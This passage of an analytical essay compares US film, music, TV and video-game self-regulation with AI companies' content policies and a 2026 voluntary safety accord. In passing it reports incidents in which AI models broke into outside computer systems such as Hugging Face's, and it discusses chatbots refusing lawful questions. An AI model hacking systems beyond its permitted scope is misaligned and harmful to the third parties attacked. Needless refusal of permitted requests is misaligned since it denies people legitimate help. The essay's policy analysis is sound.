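The association never registered the X rating as a trademark, so pornographers put it on their own films. *Midnight Cowboy* won three Academy Awards with an X, but the letter soon came to mean pornography. In 1990 the association replaced it with NC-17, which also bars children even if a parent comes with them. Many cinemas and newspapers treated the new rating much like the old one. *The Rise of the Rating System* (2019), a book chapter, cites an estimate that an X cut a film's attendance by half and an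 R by a fifth. It adds that the men who ran the first rating board had enforced the Production Code, and that producers kept negotiating with them. Directors were free to make films that would get an X or NC-17, but few studios would pay for them, and only 524 films received either rating in fifty years.

### The critics of the film ratings

For his 2006 documentary *This Film Is Not Yet Rated*, Kirby Dick hired a private investigator to identify the anonymous raters. He reported that several raters' children were all adults. According to Movie Mom's *The MPAA*, he also charged that the board treated independent and studio films inconsistently, that the raters had no qualifications, and that the appeals process was absurd.

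The association says anonymity protects raters from lobbying by film-makers and pressure groups. In 2007 it named the senior raters and appointed someone to deal with film-makers, but it kept the other names secret. A church representative whom Dick had interviewed complained in The Christian Century that the documentary ignored the system's purpose of informing parents. That complaint is fair, but it doesn't rebut the charge of unequal treatment.

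The association responds to that charge by pointing out that small companies pay lower fees and that senior raters will discuss a script with anyone. Independents submitted 75 percent of the films rated in 2017, up from 47 percent in 1969. They evidently want ratings, though they may just need them to get into cinemas. Testing for bias would require comparing how the board treated similar scenes in independent and studio films, and the board publicly explains individual decisions only with the short phrase.

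Critics also say that the board is harder on sex than on violence. The association agrees that parents are more concerned about sex. In a 2018 survey it commissioned from Nielsen, 79 percent of 1,559 parents were very or extremely concerned about graphic sex scenes and 60 percent about graphic violence. This is a good defence if the board's job is to predict what parents think, but a poor one if the aim is to protect children from harm, because the survey measured only parents' concern. Parents' answers also depended on how they were asked. About 68 percent wanted no use of the "F-word" in PG-13 films, but when parents rated imaginary films themselves, they allowed about three uses before giving an R.

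In *Not Yet Rated*, Piepenburg (2018) objects that studios have a strong incentive to seek the mildest rating they can get for the most exciting content. She cites figures for 2000 to 2011 in which films open to all ages earned an average of $67 million and restricted films $34 million. Studios tend to plan their most expensive films for a wide audience, so the rating cannot explain the whole gap. The gap still helps explain why so much violence ends up in PG-13 films. She proposes that raters rely on social science about what affects children, as some foreign boards do.

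### Music and television

The record companies adopted a much looser scheme. The Parents Music Resource Center, a group founded by Tipper Gore and other women married to prominent men in Washington, prompted a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on explicit lyrics in September 1985. Frank Zappa and other musicians testified against labels. That November the companies' trade association agreed that its members would either put a warning on explicit albums or print the lyrics. The standard "Parental Advisory" label followed in 1990, while several states were considering laws of their own. Each company decides which albums need the label, and no board checks its decisions. The label was meant only to inform, but it could also change what people heard, because Walmart refused to stock labelled albums and companies often made edited versions for it.

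Television companies had even less choice. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required new sets to contain a V-chip, which lets parents block programmes by their rating. The act gave the industry a year to devise ratings, after which the government could write its own. That December Valenti presented a scheme based on the film ratings, with categories such as TV-14. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A refined system with the V-chip is a future possibility*, critics instead wanted specific information about sex, violence and language. In July 1997 most of the networks agreed to add letters for these, but NBC refused.

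A commentator in the Los Angeles Times (1996) doubted that the film system would work on television, because homes would have only the V-chip, rather than a person at the door, to keep children from watching. A 2007 Kaiser Family Foundation survey supported the prediction, with only 16 percent of parents saying they had ever used the V-chip.

### Video games

In December 1993 Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl held a hearing on violent video games. They showed clips from *Mortal Kombat*, in which the winner of a fight can tear out the loser's heart. Lieberman then introduced a bill to set up a federal ratings body unless the industry created its own.

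Sega already rated its games, but Nintendo would not adopt a rival's system. Valenti's association offered to rate games for the industry. Harris (2019), in *Part 3* of an oral history published by the ESRB, quotes game executives who did not want to become a "stepchild" of Hollywood, which competed with them for people's spare time. They founded the ESRB in 1994 under Arthur Pober, an expert on children's education.

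Raters can't see everything that might happen in a game, as they can with a film, so Pober had publishers send in footage and declare anything controversial. Anonymous raters then chose an age category and content descriptions such as "animated blood." The two highest categories are now M, for ages 17 and over, and AO, for adults only. Not every publisher cooperated fully at first. A former employee of Acclaim told Harris that the company sometimes "forgot" to put the rating in its package design and had to add a sticker. The ESRB has been able to fine publishers since 2000.

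In June 2005 a Dutch programmer released "Hot Coffee," a small program that unlocked a sex scene in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*. The developer had disabled the scene but left it on the disc, and the ESRB had rated the game M without knowing about the scene. In July the ESRB changed the rating to AO. Big retailers would not sell AO games, so they pulled the game from their shelves until the publisher produced a version without the scene. The ESRB told publishers to disclose hidden content as well, and in 2006 it raised the maximum fine for concealment to $1 million, according to ESRB's *Our History*.

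The ESRB moved more slowly on loot boxes, which players pay for without knowing what is inside. Unlike the forgotten sex scene, which no publisher had wanted to defend, loot boxes made many publishers a great deal of money. When critics compared them to gambling in 2017, the ESRB replied that the player always receives something. The next year, under pressure from a senator, it introduced a general notice about in-game purchases. Its notices did not mention "random items" until 2020. In 2023 the researcher Leon Xiao found that about 70 percent of popular games with loot boxes on Google Play lacked the warning, although Google's store uses a rating system that the ESRB helps to run. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) obtained a $20 million settlement from the maker of *Genshin Impact* over how it sold loot boxes to children.

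### The government's audit

The FTC had tested the industries' promises before. After the Columbine High School shooting in 1999, President Clinton asked it to find out whether companies were marketing violent entertainment to children. The FTC (2000) obtained their marketing plans and published its findings that September:

| Products studied | Number | Marketed to under-17s |
|---|---|---|
| Films rated R for violence | 44 | 35 (80%) |
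| Music with explicit-content labels | 55 | 55 (100%) |
| Games rated M for violence | 118 | 83 (70%) |

Studios expressly named under-17s as part of the audience in 28 of the film plans. One studio wanted to make sure that "everyone between the ages of 12-18 was exposed to the film," according to the FTC. The evidence on music was less direct, since 40 of the 55 plans gave no target age and the FTC relied on how the companies advertised. The FTC had also chosen films and albums that sold well or were likely to appeal to the young, so the percentages don't apply to every R-rated film or labelled album. Still, the companies wrote these plans for their own use, so the plans are strong evidence of what the companies intended.

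The FTC thought the First Amendment made self-regulation the better course and did not ask Congress for a law. Valenti often quoted this view. But Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *Feds accuse industry of marketing violent material* reports that Al Gore, then running for president, threatened federal action if the companies failed to respond. Sixteen days after the FTC's report, the studios promised twelve reforms, including a committee in each company to check its marketing. The following April, the FTC (2001) wrote that the recording industry "has not visibly responded," though it found some progress elsewhere.

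By December the FTC (2001) found no express targeting of under-17s in the marketing plans for six violent R-rated films. The studios knew by then that the government might read their plans, so they may have changed the paperwork more than the advertising. In a later report, the FTC found that studios were deliberately marketing PG-13 films to children under 13. The industry had no clear rule against this.

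The FTC's undercover shopping tests are better evidence of a real change. The FTC sent children aged 13 to 16 to try to buy adult-rated products without a parent. The table shows how many succeeded, using figures from FTC releases, Techdirt's *If Your Kid's Playing M-Rated Games, You Can't Blame The Retailer* (2013), GameRevolution and Kotaku. The years are when the FTC published the results.

| Product | 2000 | 2011 | 2013 |
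|---|---|---|---|
| M-rated games | 85% | 13% | 13% |
| Tickets to R-rated films | just under half | 33% | 24% |
| R-rated DVDs | not tested | 38% | 30% |
| CDs with the advisory label | 85% | 64% | 47% |

All these products already had ratings or labels in 2000, when shops were selling games to almost any child who asked, so labels alone can't explain the improvement. The audit alone can't explain it either, because the FTC also sent shoppers to music shops, which improved much more slowly. Game companies had a board with the power to impose fines, and in 2006 the ESRB and the leading retailers set up a council whose members promised to enforce the ratings. The share of children who could buy M-rated games fell from 42 percent that year to 20 percent in 2008, according to the FTC. Several states had also just passed laws against selling violent games to minors, which gave retailers a reason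 to take the ratings seriously even though courts blocked the laws. It seems that outside pressure made the companies act, and that the game industry did best because it already had rules and an organization ready to enforce them.

### From *Brown* to the app stores

One of those state laws, California's 2005 ban on selling violent games to anyone under 18, reached the Supreme Court. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck it down by seven votes to two. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that *Ginsberg* covered only sexual material and that the United States had no tradition of keeping violent stories from children. California also had no good evidence that the games caused harm.

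Scalia then turned to the ESRB, whose ratings he said did "much to ensure that minors cannot purchase seriously violent games on their own." He cited the FTC's shopping results and thought that the small remaining gap could not justify a law. The ESRB correctly describes the decision as recognizing its effectiveness, but California would probably have lost anyway on Scalia's other objections. Still, this is the clearest case in which an industry's own scheme helped to defeat a law, and it helped partly because a government agency had measured how well the scheme worked.

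*Brown* also removed much of the threat that had helped make the ratings work. The 2013 figure for games was as low as the 2011 figure, so shops did not relax their enforcement at once. The ESRB still quotes the 2013 result, but most people now download their games, so it is weak evidence of what children can buy today.

The law on sexual material has since moved the other way. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes websites check their visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. In earlier internet cases, the Court had asked whether parents could protect children with filtering software, which would restrict adults less. In *Paxton* it applied a more lenient test, under which Texas did not have to show that age checks were the least restrictive method. An industry can therefore no longer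 defeat such a law just by pointing to a voluntary tool that might work as well. The decision left *Brown*'s protection for violent games in place.

In 2025 Utah, Texas and Louisiana went further, passing laws that require app stores to verify customers' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. These laws cover apps of every kind, including news and Bible apps, so *Paxton* gives them much less support. A federal judge blocked the Texas law that December, before it took effect, and compared it to making bookshops check every customer's age at the door. The law also required developers to give each app an age rating, whereas Valenti had devised film ratings to keep governments from classifying films.

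## What the two views imply for AI companies' commitments

The app-store laws would also cover chatbots, because people download them as apps. AI companies have also made two kinds of promise themselves. Content policies set out what a model will produce, such as whether a chatbot will write erotica or explain how to make a poison. They resemble the Production Code and the Comics Code, because a private company decides what the public can have and users cannot challenge its decision in court. Safety commitments concern how a company tests its models, who checks its work and when it will hold a model back. Nothing in the film or comics codes corresponds closely to these commitments, so the media record is mainly useful here as evidence of whether companies keep expensive promises that no law requires.

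People who make these comparisons tend to divide in the same way. Film comes up in discussions of chatbots, while writers on safety commitments more often cite financial regulation or argue about self-regulation in general.

### Film ratings and the "Hays Code" as models for AI

An essay in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, proposes a rating system for AI based on the one for films. It responds to state laws and bills that came after two teenagers died by suicide following long use of AI companions. Illinois has banned some kinds of AI therapy, and California's governor vetoed a bill on chatbots for children. The essay argues that a small company may struggle to adapt its product to every state's rules. Developers would instead voluntarily submit their models to an independent body, which would award labels such as "child-safe" or "mental-health appropriate."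 State attorneys general could pursue a company that misrepresented its rating.

The essay's history of film ratings needs correcting. In the 1960s, the best-known moral code was the studios' own, and government boards ran what local censorship survived. The essay starts its history in that decade and says that local cinemas enforced vague moral prohibitions, which studios invented ratings to escape. Its parallel with state AI laws is still fairly sound, because the studios did have reason to fear a different age limit in every city. But the essay leaves out the industry's earlier answer to differing local rules, which was a single private code that kept things off screens everywhere.

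That omission matters for the proposal because Hollywood's trade association had imposed the standards of a few dominant firms for three decades before it introduced ratings. The essay warns that a central rating body could do the same, and suggests giving seats to small developers, regulators and consumer groups.

A chatbot is also harder to rate than a film. The film board watches a finished work, whereas a model answers each user differently and its developer can change it at any time. Video games are a closer comparison. The ESRB relied on publishers' own disclosures and missed "Hot Coffee", a sex scene hidden in Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas. An AI rating would need repeated testing and penalties for developers who withheld what they knew.

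Meta has already used a film rating without involving the board that assigns it. In October 2025 it announced that PG-13 film ratings would guide what teenagers saw on Instagram and how its chatbots answered them. The Motion Picture Association objected that Meta had not consulted it and that the comparison was inaccurate. The association was protecting a trademark, but it also had a point, because no panel of parents like the one that rates films could watch everything that appears on Instagram.

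Isackson's two-part article in the magazine Fair Observer, *Is Anthropic Drafting AI's "Hays Code?"* (2026), takes its title from a comparison with the Production Code. He presents the article as a case for redesigning the relationship between people and AI, and in the second part he questions Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, about the company's use of the word "reward." The comparison can also be made between institutions, since an AI company, like Breen's office, applies its own moral rules before the public sees anything. Breen also stopped films on subjects the Code never mentioned, and a cautious model may likewise refuse a lawful question because it resembles a forbidden one.

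The big difference is that the Code bound nearly every American studio, while each AI company writes its own policy. A user refused by one chatbot can try another, but industry-wide content rules would remove that option. Historians could study Breen's decisions because his letters survived, but outsiders see few chatbot refusals. If companies published the number of refusals by subject, with samples, it would be much easier to tell whether their policies suppress lawful speech as the Code did.

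### The White House accord

The main American safety commitments now come from a one-page document that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. They were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Trump published it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence," using his preferred name for AI of all kinds, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. It is also known as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities." Each company promised to have:

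1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended;
2. an internal team to oversee safety, with enough authority to keep models from hacking into other systems;
3. an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work;
4. an independent committee of its board to review the internal and external reports.

The accord followed a series of incidents in which AI models broke into outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that, on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months earlier. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies had already adopted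 or promised some of the accord's measures.

The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding," and its text says only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. It also had no deadlines at first, but the companies agreed to some at a meeting on 3 December, which Stan (2026) describes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

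A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force oversees all this. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it, and Trump also chose the FTC chairman to help lead it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). In October the task force told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The FTC's involvement could be important because the agency could examine AI companies' safety records much as it examined the entertainment companies' marketing plans in 2000.

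Supporters see the accord as a reasonable beginning. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves questions unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor quoted by Rugaber and colleagues, thinks it balances regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including in safety. The accord also provides for outside auditors, which gives it a better start than the Production Code had in 1930, when producers judged one another's films.

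Critics object that the companies decide what the promises mean. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Brookings Institution, 2026), Wheeler argues that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. For example, a company could meet every deadline with weak standards and a narrow audit. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

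In July, after AI executives proposed a shared framework to the G7 governments, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting the offer, provided that governments and civil society took part and the results were enforceable.

### A standards body and Anthropic's pause

Two weeks before the accord, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a common standards body. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had called in July for an organization to test the most powerful systems before their release. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, and expected the industry to provide most of the money. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) also reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the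 Canadian AI company Cohere, objected and accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

The law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, an industry body, and a federal agency approves its rules. An AI body without that legal support would be more like the Hays Office. Gomez's complaint has a precedent in the Justice Department's 1938 case against the big studios. A testing body could avoid the same charge by publishing its criteria and applying them to its founders first.

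Anthropic's recent history helps explain why a company might want common rules. Its safety policy had committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it dropped that commitment, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one careful developer stopped while less careful ones carried on. Koppes described much the same problem among the Hollywood studios before 1934.

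The argument is serious, but it also shows that a voluntary promise may be worth little once competition gets fierce. Anthropic remains free to pause, and companies do sometimes hold back. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model the day before the accord, according to Rugaber and colleagues. But outsiders have no way to insist that a company hold back.

### Whether a law is a credible threat

Media companies regulated themselves fastest when a law seemed imminent, as with video game and television ratings. Defenders of ratings think this is how self-regulation should work, while critics of the codes think it let legislators get restrictions they could never have defended in court.

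Federal legislation is less of a threat to AI companies. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump opposes it and Congress is at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI had been "rendered obsolete." States are passing laws, but mostly about chatbots and automated decisions, which puts more pressure on content policies than on safety commitments. California is a partial exception because it already requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Abroad, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

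Lawsuits may put some of the pressure on AI companies to regulate themselves that bills put on the film and game industries. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims." A law that made companies test whether a model can break into computers would restrict speech much less directly than the law in *Brown* did, so it would probably have a better chance of surviving a constitutional challenge. Rules about what a chatbot may say would be more vulnerable.

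The coming deadlines will provide some evidence. If the companies' January standards go well beyond what they were doing before September, a weak threat may be enough to change their behavior. A better test would compare how the same companies treat duties California can enforce with how they treat promises made only in the accord.

### Whether anyone can refuse a model

The film and comics codes held only while cinemas and wholesalers refused to carry work without a seal. Game retailers used the same power against *San Andreas*.

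AI developers mostly sell directly to their customers over the internet. Under an order that Trump signed in June, companies may give national security agencies early access to models with strong hacking abilities, but even those agencies cannot block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

Open-weight models are harder still to control, because anyone can download them and run them on their own machines. Once thousands of people have copied a model, its developer can't withdraw it the way a cinema could withdraw a film. Several Chinese companies publish capable models this way, and none of them signed the accord. Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign it either.

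Some businesses could still act as gatekeepers. Advanced models need large numbers of chips, many of which come from Nvidia, and most companies rent computing power from a few cloud providers. App stores could reject a chatbot. Banks and hospitals could refuse to buy a model that has not passed an audit, which might matter more to developers than anything the task force does. But the accord does not oblige signatories to refuse business to companies that ignore it, and a joint refusal might raise the same antitrust problems the Hays Office faced.

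The comparison with the seal is weak so far. It would be much stronger if a cloud provider, an app store or a large customer turned down a profitable model because it had failed an audit, and the developer then fixed the model instead of finding another outlet.

### Whether the auditors are independent

Hollywood's jury of producers is the clearest example of the risk in letting an industry judge itself. The parents on the film rating board are more independent, although the film companies pay a fee for each rating. Much of the best evidence about ratings came from the FTC, which the companies did not fund.

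The accord calls for an "independent" auditor, but Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not define who may do the work or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. An audit firm might help design a company's controls and then give them a favourable report, or agree to leave the most serious risks out of its review. Desai runs a company that sells such audits, so she stands to gain from stricter professional standards, but her objection is sound. She wants auditors to disclose their business relationships, publish their methods and submit to outside review of their own work. She also mentions a new certification for AI agents that includes retesting every quarter, which would help with models that keep changing.

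AI is harder than games for outsiders to inspect. The FTC could check game sales by sending a 13-year-old into a shop with money to try to buy one. Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes specialists, a lot of computing power and access that only the developer can give. Trump himself told reporters that it was "very hard" for outsiders to "get into these models," even though the accord he was discussing relies on outside auditors.

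The December deadline will show only whether the companies have hired auditors. Their contracts would reveal more, especially if they let the auditor choose what to examine and publish bad news. Tests of some of the same models by a government laboratory would also help. If the laboratory's findings were consistently worse than the private auditors', that would be good evidence that being hired by the developer had affected the auditors' judgement. If an auditor's report delayed a lucrative release, that would be evidence of independence.

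### Whether a label can protect other people

Valenti's case for ratings works best when the person at risk of harm is the one using the product, so it suits AI companions fairly well. Parents could use a reliable "child-safe" label to choose a chatbot, which is the hope in the ProMarket essay, although they often ignore the tools they have, as they did with the V-chip. Researchers could use existing methods to test whether the labels work, by asking how many parents use them and having teenagers try to get past the age limits.

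A label warning OpenAI's customers would not have protected the systems of Hugging Face, which was the victim of OpenAI's models. A label also would not protect people whom criminals attack with a chatbot's help, and a label describing a model's hacking skills might even attract such criminals. In these cases, banning certain uses or withholding the model makes more sense than rating it.

The earlier campaigners also feared harm to other people, because they expected films and comics to inspire crimes, but their evidence was poor. AI can cause harm far more directly, because a model can carry out an attack itself. AI companies therefore have a better reason for some prohibitions than the studios or comics publishers had. That doesn't justify every refusal, and a vague rule against "harmful" content could be stretched as easily as the Comics Code's ban on anything against its "spirit and intent."

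Incident records would help separate the two kinds of case if they showed who was hurt, whether the victim had been using the model, and which safeguard failed. If the task force published the incident reports it has asked for, outsiders could check whether a prohibition prevented attacks or mostly blocked people with ordinary questions.
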